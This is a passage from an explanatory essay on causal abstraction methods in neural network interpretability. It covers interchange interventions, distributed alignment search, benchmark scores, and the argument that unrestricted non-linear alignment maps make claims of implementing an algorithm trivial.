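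The evidence for the exact variable is weaker. The researchers also tested variables that depended on one extra word, or on one or two fewer. All did worse, but one that added the first sentence's subject noun still reached 37.2%, which is 11 examples out of 1,000 below the original variable. Each figure is the best result from many locations, and even the best hypothesis left out more than 60% of the examples.

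### Where an interpretation holds

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of graph to find out why a hypothesis fails on some inputs. They keep only inputs that the network answers correctly, find a candidate alignment, and connect pairs of inputs whose swaps succeed in both directions. They then search for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are connected. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, which tests whether the split holds beyond the original sample.

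In their simplest experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are statements about whether certain tokens are equal. Each statement was true half the time. One location seemed to hold the final answer, but its IIA was only 78%. When they split the inputs into two groups, "p and q" was false throughout one group and true throughout the other.

We would expect this pattern if the location held only r. When "p and q" is false, the final answer is the same as r, so swapping r has the same effect as swapping the answer. When "p and q" is true in both inputs, the answer is "true" regardless of r. Swaps between the groups succeed only if r is true in the source, which happens half the time. A location that held only r would therefore have an overall IIA of about 81%, close to the observed 78%. If the swap had no effect, the IIA would be 53%.

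Li and colleagues then added "p and q" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which let them locate p and q individually. They concluded that the network computes "(p and q) or r", not the logically equivalent "(p or r) and (q or r)".

They also tested Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, on lists of ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about one of them. They hypothesized that the model finds the position of the relevant statement and uses it to retrieve the answer. Only 24% of input pairs were connected. The hypothesis worked when the relevant statement was among the first three or was the last one, and mostly failed in between. Selecting new inputs by this rule gave an IIA of 90%. Selecting them with a classifier gave 98%. The classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites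 the model's activations as a combination of a few features out of a large set.

For the third result, Li and colleagues tried to isolate the representation of the language spoken in a city in Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta. The overall IIA was 14.3%, but it was about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. Because the cities in each group share a language, swapping the language should never change the answer, so a swap that does nothing also succeeds. The grouping shows where the hypothesis fails, but the high scores within groups are not good evidence that it holds anywhere.

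The method needs a reasonable hypothesis to start from. Li and colleagues mostly tested hypotheses with a single variable, and with several interacting variables, errors may accumulate until no large group is left.

### How certain a score is

IIA is an average over a sample, and researchers often watch it while the experiment is running. If they stop when it looks good or search for failures, ordinary error bars are misleading. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an estimate of an average over a stated population of inputs and interventions.

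If researchers fix the number of swaps n in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says how many they need for a margin of error ε at confidence 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 738 swaps. A margin of 1 point requires about 18,400. To allow for repeated checking, Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that researchers can update after every swap. With 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true average, so researchers can stop after any swap.

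The more efficient version tests each possible average m with an imaginary gambler, who starts with 1 unit and bets that m is wrong. Each result B, between 0 and 1, multiplies the gambler's capital by 1 + λ(B − m), where λ is a stake chosen before seeing the result. If m is the true average, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, so we can rule out any m whose gambler has reached 20.

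Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that classifies handwritten digits. One version kept 256 of the 512 neurons in a hidden layer, choosing those with the most variable activations. When each test swapped each of these neurons with probability 0.1, the simplified network and the original agreed 99% of the time. The betting method needed 64 tests to establish that the true rate was at least 90%, while a confidence sequence based on Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,141. Raising the swap probability to 0.5 lowered agreement to 69%, even though neither network had changed. An agreement rate therefore means little unless researchers also report which interventions they sampled.

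The framework also lets researchers search for failures by sampling the swaps most likely to fail, then weighting the results so that the average still refers to the original population. If they compare many locations and report the best, they need wider intervals, for example by dividing the 5% error probability by the number of locations. Asiaee is clear that all this shows only how precisely researchers have measured the score, not whether the hypothesis captures the network's causal structure.

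### Patching, mediation, ablation and causal scrubbing

Other researchers call the same operation activation patching or, as Geiger and colleagues note, resampling ablation. Many patching studies have no explicit algorithm to compare with. They copy activations from a run on a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted one, and measure how much of the clean behaviour returns:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

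For example, Asiaee evaluated circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences that the model has to complete with the recipient's name. Restoring each circuit recovered 96–97% of the clean behaviour. This shows that the heads matter a great deal for the task, but not which variable each one computes.

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a particular component. In the small network from the first section, raising X from 2 to 5 raises Y from 2 to 14, a total effect of 12. The intervention on H showed that 9 of this passes through H, so the remaining 3 comes directly from X. Geiger and colleagues show that a component carries the whole effect when a chain of three variables (input, component, output) is an abstraction of the network. The chain from X to H to Y is not an abstraction of this network, because X also affects Y directly.

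Ablation also fits the framework. Its high-level model has an input, an output and a variable for whether the component is intact, but none for what it represents.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, also starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm, but it intervenes only on the network. It replaces activations that are irrelevant under the hypothesis with their values on random inputs. It replaces relevant activations with their values on other inputs that give the corresponding high-level variable the same value. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform about as well as before.

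Causal scrubbing is in one respect a stricter test than ordinary interchange interventions, because it intervenes on every connection at once and can give one neuron different values along different paths to the output. It may therefore reveal failures under combinations of values that simpler swaps never produce.

Causal scrubbing is also more lenient in one respect, because it never tests whether changing a variable has the predicted effect. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, neurons P1 and P2 compare the first pair of inputs, and P3 and P4 compare the second. Someone might wrongly propose that each pair of neurons carries all four inputs, and that the network uses P1 and P2 to compare the second pair of inputs and P3 and P4 to compare the first. Causal scrubbing accepts this hypothesis, because it replaces a pair's activations only with those from inputs that agree on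 all four values, which changes nothing. Interchange interventions on P1 and P2 give the hypothesis an IIA of 50%, no better than if the swap had no effect on the output.

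## Finding variables that are spread over many neurons

An interchange intervention tests a variable only if researchers make the swap in the right place. Early studies searched for that place by trying one candidate after another, using whole neurons or whole hidden states. A layer of 768 neurons has 2⁷⁶⁸ possible groups, so the search can easily miss a good one. A good group may also not exist, because networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also help represent other variables.

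### Why groups of neurons can fail

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The network computes "p and q" from two inputs, x1 and x2, which are 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden neurons:

H1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2

H2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network answers "true" if H1 + H2 is above 1.8. It's always right, since the sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is the input rotated by 20°.

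The obvious alignment pairs H1 with p and H2 with q. One test of it swaps the value of p from the source input (1, 1) into the base input (0, 1). In the algorithm, p becomes true and q was already true, so the output should be "true". In the network, H1 takes its source value of 0.60 while H2 keeps its base value of 0.94. The sum is 1.54, and the network outputs "false". This is the only failure among the 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs, but an exact abstraction allows none.

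The hypothesis about the algorithm is right, but we swapped the wrong coordinates. If we rotate the hidden state back by 20°, we get two new coordinates that equal x1 and x2. Swapping the first of these in the same test gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28), and the network correctly answers "true". Every other swap works as well.

### Changing coordinates

In their 2025 theory, Geiger and colleagues call this kind of re-description a bijective translation. It uses an invertible function, so we can convert the old variables to the new ones and back without losing information. To run a mechanism of the new model, we translate the current values back to the old variables, run the old mechanisms and translate the result into the new variables. They prove that the new model is always an exact transformation of the old one. We can therefore re-describe a layer with any invertible function, but we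 still have to test whether some of the new coordinates play the role of a high-level variable. An invertible function that re-describes a layer's activations for this purpose is called an alignment map.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores a variable along the direction (1, 1), so later layers read the variable from the sum of the two activations and perhaps use the difference for something else. The new coordinates are the sum and the difference (dividing both by √2 makes this an exact rotation). The base state is (3, 1) and the source state is (1, 5).

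| Hidden state | Neurons | Sum | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (3, 1) | 4 | −2 |
| Source | (1, 5) | 6 | 4 |
| Base with the source's sum | (4, 2) | 6 | −2 |
| Base with the source's first neuron | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Base with the source's second neuron | (3, 5) | 8 | 2 |

Only the third row does what we want, which is to take the sum from the source and leave the difference unchanged. Swapping either neuron alone gives a sum that neither input produced, and swapping both would copy the source's difference too.

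Setting the sum to 6 while keeping the difference fixed is an interventional, an edit whose result depends on the original values. It turns (3, 1) into (4, 2), but (0, 0) into (3, 3). The edited mechanism computes the layer as usual, translates the result into the new coordinates, overrides the chosen coordinate and translates back.

Edits that fix coordinates of a single invertible map always form an intervention algebra, so they work like ordinary interventions. Edits that we define separately may not, because their order can matter. Suppose we set the sum by moving along (1, 1), as above, but set the first neuron by changing that neuron alone. Starting from (3, 1), setting the sum to 6 and then the first neuron to 0 gives (0, 2). The other order gives (2.5, 3.5). In both orders, the second edit changes the value that the first one set, so under these edits the sum and the first neuron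 can't count as two separate variables.

### Distributed alignment search

In the example we knew the direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it by gradient descent. Researchers choose a layer with d activations and a number k of dimensions for the variable. They start with a random rotation R, a d × d matrix whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Training then repeats these steps:

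1. Pick a base input and a source input, and work out what the algorithm outputs when its variable takes the source value.
2. Run the network on both inputs and multiply each hidden state by R.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated state with the source's.
4. Multiply by the inverse of R to return to ordinary neurons, and run the rest of the network.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjust R to bring them closer.

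If the algorithm has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates and its own source input. The loss is

loss(R) = Σ CE(H(b, s), L_R(b, s))

where the sum runs over pairs of base b and source s, H(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the swap, L_R(b, s) is the network's output after the swap in the coordinates R, and CE is the cross-entropy. The network's weights stay frozen throughout. DAS therefore can't teach the network the algorithm. It can only look for directions in which the network already responds as the algorithm predicts.

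Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which did no better than chance on the task. DAS couldn't raise the IIA in small networks, but it could once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input, because a big enough random network contains some directions that happen to work.

### Equality and entailment

In the first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality, with a random vector standing for each object, until it made no errors even on new vectors. They then looked for the two variables that record whether each pair matches. In a first layer of 16 neurons, DAS reached an IIA of 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two and 100% with eight. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and the neuron-based alignment closest to the one DAS had learned reached 73%. These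 are the best of three runs, scored on the training data, but the gap between DAS and the neuron-based methods is large. In the second and third layers DAS found little, presumably because the network had already combined the two variables.

A subspace that stored the two objects of a pair would also get a perfect score, since swapping the objects swaps whether they match. To check for this, Geiger and colleagues froze the first rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace, looking for a part that carried the identity of the first object. IIA was 51%, about chance, so the network had computed whether the objects matched and stored the result separately from the objects themselves.

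The second experiment had the opposite result. It used a BERT model fine-tuned on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. "Someone in a taxi" entails "someone in a car", but a negation reverses the relation, so "not playing sitars" doesn't entail "not playing instruments". The algorithm has one variable for whether the first word entails the second and one for whether there is a negation. In layer 9, DAS found both variables with an IIA of 100%, using 256 of the 768 dimensions for each. The best neuron-based alignment scored 51%.

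But this time the second rotation found the first word's identity inside the entailment subspace, with an IIA of 97–98%. The subspace encoded the identities of the two words rather than a single entailment variable. The algorithm can still be a correct abstraction, because an alignment may map a pair of words to a single yes or no. But this doesn't mean that BERT had already computed the entailment by layer 9 and stored the answer there.

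### Boundless DAS on a language model

DAS leaves k for the researcher to choose, which is expensive when a hidden state has thousands of dimensions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made k learnable too and called the result Boundless DAS. Each rotated coordinate i gets a weight between 0 and 1, which determines how much of the source's value replaces the base's:

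weight(i) = sigmoid((i − start)/β) · sigmoid((end − i)/β)

The sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the boundaries between the variables' blocks of coordinates and gradually shrinks β, so the weights approach 0 or 1. Wu and colleagues round the weights to 0 or 1 for the final test.

They applied it to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters that was popular at the time. The prompt told Alpaca to answer "yes" only if a price lay in a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms, all of which solve the task perfectly:

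| Intermediate variables | IIA with a random rotation | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | about 50% | 90% |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | about 50% | 86% |
| The midpoint of the range | about 60% | 70% |
| The range itself | about 60% | 72% |

Because Alpaca sometimes makes mistakes and the algorithms never do, IIA can't be expected to rise much above 85%. The two algorithms that check limits reached that level. The variables were clearest around layer 10, a token or two after the price, and appeared later at the last token before the answer. Each took up only 5–10% of the dimensions.

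Wu and colleagues also tested whether the learned directions worked in other settings. Directions trained on the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 95% on the range 2.51 to 5.51. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt, or asking for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", only lowered the best score from 86% to 83%.

These checks matter more than the main scores. On an untrained model of the same size, Boundless DAS reached an IIA of up to 69%, barely better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It could even find directions that pushed this model towards outputting "dog" or "give". The untrained model's score fell to zero on every transfer check.

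### Scores on a shared benchmark

Both of these 2023 studies used tasks that their authors chose. *MIB* has since provided a standard set of tasks, newer models and input pairs, so that researchers can compare methods directly. Entrants submit an alignment map and the coordinates that are supposed to encode a variable. One task is two-digit addition, where the variable is whether a 1 is carried. With the base "17 + 25" and the source "30 + 47", replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

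Other tasks use multiple-choice questions and separate the correct option's position from its letter. Suppose the correct option comes second in the base and fourth in the source. Swapping in the source's position should make the model give the letter of the base's fourth option, while swapping in the source's letter should make it give that letter.

The table gives IIA in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, first averaged over layers and then for the best layer. The letter and position scores are for grade-school science questions. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reprints the benchmark's scores and adds the random subspace for comparison.

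| What researchers swap | Letter | Position | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 17 (28) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |
| Whole hidden state | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Selected principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| Selected neurons | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| DAS subspace | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |

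DAS does best overall, and sparse autoencoder features do no better than plain neurons. I would give little weight to the 100% for swapping the whole hidden state, because late in the network this just copies the source's answer. Plain neurons come surprisingly close to DAS on the position variable. The benchmark selects them with a mask learned by gradient descent, which suggests that neuron groups did poorly in earlier work partly because they were chosen by brute-force search.

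The carry scores are harder to interpret. On Gemma-2-2B, DAS scores only 35% in its best layer, compared with 43% for selected neurons. Perhaps the methods fail to find the carry, or the model adds in some other way. We can't determine which from the benchmark, because nobody knows what algorithm the model uses.

One team entered this track in a 2025 shared task built on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team achieved significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Non-linear maps need extra caution, because a sufficiently flexible one can make almost any algorithm fit the network.

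### Discovering the variables from activations

All of these methods require someone to propose a variable first. That's reasonable for a network that does addition, but not for one that predicts protein structures in ways nobody understands. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the high-level model from the activations alone.

Saulus and colleagues assume that neurons influence one another only through a small number of hidden factors. If 64 neurons affect 64 others through three factors, we can replace up to 4,096 direct connections with at most 192 connections into the factors and 192 out of them. They prove that the model containing only the factors is an exact transformation of the model containing only the neurons, whatever the distribution of background conditions. Their proof relies on interventionals, which can change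 part of a mechanism without replacing all of it. Fixing one neuron changes a factor's mechanism in this way, so even an intervention on a single neuron has a high-level counterpart.

A further assumption, called the anchor assumption, makes the factors recoverable from data. Each factor must have at least one neuron that feeds into no other factor, and at least one neuron that no other factor influences. The pattern of connections between neurons and factors is then unique, apart from the order of the factors. The factors' values can still be recovered only up to a relabelling, which reduces to a change of scale and offset if the factors depend linearly on the neurons.

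The method fits a model that predicts each neuron from the factors, while penalties enforce the anchors, keep connections sparse and rule out loops. On artificial data with known factors, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83. Randomly rotating the true factors still left correlations of 0.64–0.70 in the reported cases, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds.

They also trained five small networks to decide whether a number below a million is divisible by 6, and fitted three factors to the 96 hidden neurons. The factors averaged 0.72 on a 0-to-1 measure of dependence for relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2, and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by an unrelated prime. One factor tracked divisibility by 2 quite well, with a correlation of 0.80. Dependence was much weaker for divisibility by 3, at 0.32.

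Like a probe, this comparison shows only that the factors are related to the concepts. Saulus and colleagues did not intervene on the factors to see whether the network's answers changed as predicted, and they leave that to future work. The theory also assumes that the number of factors is known, and they leave to future work what happens when that number is wrong.

### Specifying behaviour instead of an algorithm

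Muratore and Mathis make a smaller change. They point out that DAS uses only the answer that the high-level algorithm gives after each swap, not the algorithm's internal steps, so researchers could specify that answer directly. Their method, Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), requires a list of possible answers, one for each value of the variable, and a rule for how a swap should change the model's choice among them.

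For a multiple-choice question with options labelled X, C, P and A, the list is those four letters in order. If the model gives C a probability of 0.70 and each of the others 0.05, rescaling these to add up to 1 gives about 0.82 for the second position and 0.06 for each of the rest. After a swap, the model's rescaled probabilities on the base should match those on the source, position by position. For example, if the model favours the fourth option in the source, it should answer A in a base labelled X, C, P and A, whatever letters the source used. Muratore and Mathis then train a subspace much as DAS does, but they pair prompts randomly and use the frozen model's own probabilities as targets, so nobody has to supply the correct answers.

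PSI's published scores are mostly a little higher than DAS's. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best-layer score for the position variable on science questions is 92% with PSI and 84% with DAS. But PSI had more data and more training, and when Muratore and Mathis equalised both, the two methods performed about equally well. On a benchmark task about the attributes of cities, where the model's probabilities are more spread out, PSI did worse than DAS.

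PSI's clearest advantage is on questions that the model gets wrong. Muratore and Mathis looked at 111 pairs in which Gemma-2-2B answered the source question incorrectly. Swapping the subspace transferred the model's wrong answer 86% of the time with PSI, and 72% of the time with a subspace trained on correct answers. This makes sense, because we can infer little about the model's state from the correct answer to a question it got wrong.

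PSI can also work without a source prompt. Muratore and Mathis train a small controller that writes a requested answer directly into the subspace. On held-out multiple-choice prompts, the model gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 81.7% when the same controller was used in a DAS subspace. For the carry in addition, PSI reached only 64%, where chance is 50%.

I think PSI removes less of the prior hypothesis than it first appears to, because researchers still have to name the variable and predict what swapping it will do. For multiple-choice questions, there was little algorithm to remove, since the benchmark's own high-level model just looks up the correct position in a table. For addition, the list must contain the sum with the carry and the sum without it, so researchers have to solve the problem to write the list. Muratore and Mathis also warn that more than one subspace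 may produce the specified behaviour, and that a subspace can change the output by a route unrelated to the variable it is supposed to represent.

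## Why unrestricted alignment maps make the claim empty

DAS uses only rotations as alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible function, however complicated, which is too much freedom. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild conditions, a network that solves a task is a perfect match for every algorithm that solves the same task.

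### Five premises and a lookup table

The theorem covers swaps of internal values that some input, or some earlier swap, produces. These are the swaps that researchers perform in practice. It has five premises:

- *Countable inputs.* We can list the possible inputs one after another, as we can the whole numbers.
- *No lost information.* Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state, at any layer.
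- *Reachable outputs.* At every layer, each possible output has some hidden state from which the network gives that output. No input has to produce that state.
- *Matching order.* The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
- *A solved task.* The network gives the correct output on every input.

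The idea of the proof is easiest to see in hierarchical equality with binary inputs. There are only 16 possible inputs, so we can number them 1 to 16. Suppose a network solves the task and has a layer of two neurons that keeps all 16 inputs apart. We want to show that this layer contains B1, the variable for whether the first pair matches. We build the alignment map in three steps:

1. For each input n, let the map translate its hidden state into the new coordinates (n, n). Either coordinate alone identifies the input, so we can read B1 from the first.
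2. Consider a swap of the first coordinate from a source s into a base b. The result is (s, b). If s and b differ, no input produces this combination, so we are still free to choose which hidden state it stands for. There are 16 × 15 = 240 such combinations.
3. For each one, work out what the algorithm outputs on b when B1 has its value from s. Then pick an unused hidden state from which the network gives that output, and let (s, b) stand for it.

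For example, if s is (1, 0, 0, 0) and b is (1, 1, 0, 0), the algorithm's answer is "different", so we pick a hidden state that makes the network answer "different". When we choose every hidden state this way, every swap succeeds and IIA is 100%. But the map is just a lookup table of 240 answers that we took from the algorithm. The network only had to turn each hidden state into one of the two answers it could already give.

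We could fill in the same table for a rival algorithm in which the variable for the first pair has no effect on the output. We would let (s, b) stand for a hidden state that gives b's own answer. The network would match this algorithm perfectly too, even though changing the variable can change the answer in the original algorithm and never does in the rival.

The general proof works through the network layer by layer. With infinitely many inputs, each coordinate is a real number that uniquely identifies the input. The map then has to match each of countably many combinations to a hidden state. Uncountably many hidden states produce each output, because a small enough change to a hidden state leaves the output unchanged. An unused state is therefore always available.

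### How plausible the premises are

Text meets the premise about inputs because every text is a finite string of tokens. Digital images meet it too, but arbitrary real numbers don't. Computers round real numbers, which makes the set of possible inputs finite, but it also makes the set of hidden states finite, so the construction can run out of unused states. This hardly matters for a language model, where each token is one of some tens of thousands and its hidden state contains hundreds of numbers. It does matter for a network like one that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 16 input numbers and 16 neurons per layer. Such a network has roughly as many possible inputs as hidden states, and the construction needs a separate state for every pair of inputs.

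The requirement to keep all information is harder to meet. The hand-built network for hierarchical equality does not meet it, because the inputs (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0) both set every hidden neuron to zero, so no alignment map could recover the value of the first input from the hidden layers. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights keep all information with probability 1. Two inputs could give the same hidden state only if some weight took one exact value, which has probability zero, even across countably many pairs of inputs. They have no such proof for trained networks, but when they ran 1.28 million random inputs through a small trained network, no two gave the same hidden state, nor did any in nine repeats with other random seeds.

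The requirement that every output be reachable is easy to meet when there are only two answers. A language model has many more possible outputs than numbers in its hidden state, so some tokens could in theory be impossible to produce, but in practice all seem reachable. The premise about order excludes algorithms that need more successive steps than the network has layers. This rarely matters for the short algorithms that researchers test on large models.

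The last premise limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same outputs as the network. If the premises hold and any map is allowed, the claim that the network implements an algorithm adds nothing to the claim that their outputs match, so it doesn't explain how the network works.

### What a flexible map finds in practice

A map may exist but be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some. Their non-linear maps are RevNets, neural networks whose layers all have exact inverses. They compared these with rotations and groups of neurons, measuring IIA on inputs not used to train the maps.

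The first task was hierarchical equality, with a network like the one in the original DAS study. Matching variables to groups of neurons generally gave the lowest IIA. With rotations, IIA for the variables that record whether a pair matches fell substantially in the third layer, much as in that study. With a ten-layer RevNet, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so one could not tell from those scores alone where in the network the comparison takes place.

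They also applied the maps to a network with random weights, which can't do the task. The most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80%, where chance is about 50%.

I think a less prominent experiment is more damaging, because it has a known right answer. The network receives three pairs of objects and must compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", where p, q and r are true if the first, second and third pairs match, respectively. This formula is logically equivalent to "q and (p or r)". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store "p and q" and "q and r" in its second layer, and another to store q and "p or r" there.

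| Network trained to store | Map | IIA for the right algorithm | IIA for the other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "p and q", "q and r" | neuron groups or rotation | about 100% | about 75% |
| "p and q", "q and r" | RevNet | about 100% | almost as high |
| q, "p or r" | neuron groups or rotation | about 100% | about 65% |
| q, "p or r" | RevNet | about 100% | about 100% |

The simple maps identified the algorithm that each network had learned. The RevNet could hardly distinguish it from the alternative.

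Sutter and colleagues then studied language models on indirect object identification, where a model has to complete a sentence such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The correct answer is "Juana", the name that appears only once. The proposed algorithm has a single variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. If the order is ABBA, as in this example, the algorithm outputs the first name, and otherwise the second. Replacing the variable's value with its value from an ABAB sentence should therefore make the model answer "Kristi".

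The models came from Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Of the four sizes tested, only the two largest (160 and 410 million parameters) learned the task, yet the RevNet aligned perfectly with the untrained versions of all four. The largest model started to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer RevNet scored almost perfectly on it at every stage of training. Scores for rotations rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

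Untrained models don't meet the theorem's last premise, so the theorem doesn't explain these results. A likely explanation is that the base and source are almost never the same input. If they were the same, the swap would change nothing, and an untrained model would give its own unreliable answer. When they differ, the swap creates a new hidden state, even if both inputs have the same value for the variable. Training the map can then make this state produce the required answer.

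### Where the flexible map failed

The RevNet did not always succeed. For hierarchical equality, Sutter and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object. IIA stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. When trained on the usual 1.28 million examples, the RevNet never got above 55% even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99% on them, which suggests that it could memorise a small training set but not a large one.

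The table is probably hard to learn because hidden states that agree on both equalities can lie extremely close together. In the first layer, the closest such pair was about 0.0006 apart on average, compared with 0.011 for the closest pair that differed on at least one equality. The network still encodes the identity of the first object, but only in very small differences between hidden states.

In the main experiment on indirect object identification, the training and test sentences differed but could contain the same names. The most informative failure came when Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing. They could then no longer align the untrained model with the algorithm, but for the trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly and rotations scored reasonably high.

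Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting. But their learned maps often worked on unseen inputs from the same distribution, and they leave the reason as an open question.

### Rocks, walls and computations

Philosophers had encountered a similar problem decades earlier. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to a table. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument with a rock and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Between 12:00 and 12:07, the rock's exact physical state never repeats, because radiation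 from its surroundings keeps changing it. Let s1 be the range of states it passes through in the first minute, s2 the range in the second, and so on up to s7. If we define state a as "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and state b as "s2, s4 or s6", the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, as the automaton requires.

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) makes a similar claim about the wall behind him. Some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the word processor WordStar, so on the standard definition the wall is running WordStar. The philosopher Shagrir points out that such claims imply that a human and a rock have the same functional organization. That would be a serious problem for anyone who thinks that having a mind means implementing the right computation.

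Chalmers replies that implementation requires more than the right sequence of states. The rock must go from a to b reliably, but in slightly different surroundings it might have done something else. The rock must also have counterparts for any states in the automaton's table that never came up during those seven minutes, and these must change as the table specifies. Putnam's mapping fits one run of the automaton and leaves out what would have happened otherwise.

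But Chalmers then shows that this reply isn't enough. Suppose the rock contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays in whatever position it is put in. We can match one dial position to the automaton's run from state A, another to a run from a state not yet covered, and so on until every state in its transition table is covered. Any system with a clock and a dial therefore implements every automaton that takes no input, including what the automaton would have done if it had been in a different state.

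Chalmers's eventual solution uses automata whose states have several components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another in the right way. This is close to constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues see Sutter and colleagues' theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, because it holds even under these requirements. Each variable has its own coordinate, every swap has the predicted effect, and the inputs and outputs keep their ordinary meaning, but the result is still trivial because the alignment map can redraw the parts freely.

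Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation, one that requires causal relations among a program's states, could probably block the conclusion about the wall. The theorem shows that this requirement works only if we also restrict the mapping. But Searle thought a deeper problem would remain under any definition. He held that computation is not an intrinsic physical property, because a physical state counts as a computational state only if someone interprets it that way.

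### Implementation relative to a class of maps

Geiger and colleagues respond by making the choice of maps part of the definition. Let C be a class of translations, such as all rotations or all invertible functions. A network implements an algorithm relative to C if some translation in C turns the network into a model of which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction. They call this abstraction under translation. If C contains only the translation that changes nothing, we look for groups of neurons. If C contains the rotations, we look for what DAS can find, and if it contains every translation, the theorem applies.

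Their hard case is a circuit they call M*. It is the circuit discussed earlier in which D1 records whether the first pair matches, but only D2, which computes the whole answer, affects the output. We can translate M* into the original circuit, which compares B1 with B2, using two rules:

B1 = D1

B2 = XNOR(D1, D2)

The second rule works because D2 encodes whether the two pairs have the same status, so we can infer the second pair's status from D2 and the first pair's status. The translation is invertible because D2 = XNOR(B1, B2).

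| Run on input (1, 1, 0, 0) | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | same |
| B1 held at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | different |

The intervention has the effect that the original circuit predicts. But in M*, holding B1 at 0 requires both holding D1 at 0 and giving D2 a new mechanism, which computes whether the third and fourth inputs differ. The change to D1 still has no effect on the answer, which changes only because of D2's new mechanism.

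Allowing only linear maps would exclude this translation. After a swap in linear coordinates, the new value of D2 is the sum of a term from the source and a term from the base. Let s1 be the term from a source whose first pair matches, and s0 the term from one whose first pair doesn't. Let b1 be the term from a base whose second pair matches, and b0 the term from one whose second pair doesn't. Suppose the answer is "same" when D2 is above some cutoff. The original circuit then requires s1 + b1 and s0 + b0 to be above the cutoff, and s1 + b0 and s0 + b1 to be below it. This is impossible because the first two sums have the same total as the last two.

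The same reasoning applies to the last hidden layer of a network with two possible answers, if the answer depends only on a weighted sum of that layer's activations. This probably helps explain why rotations did badly in the third layer of the equality network. A RevNet can succeed there because it can compute the comparison itself.

Some networks seem to store variables non-linearly, and a search limited to linear maps would miss those variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol and the vector's order of magnitude encodes that symbol's position. When they wrote, they knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model.

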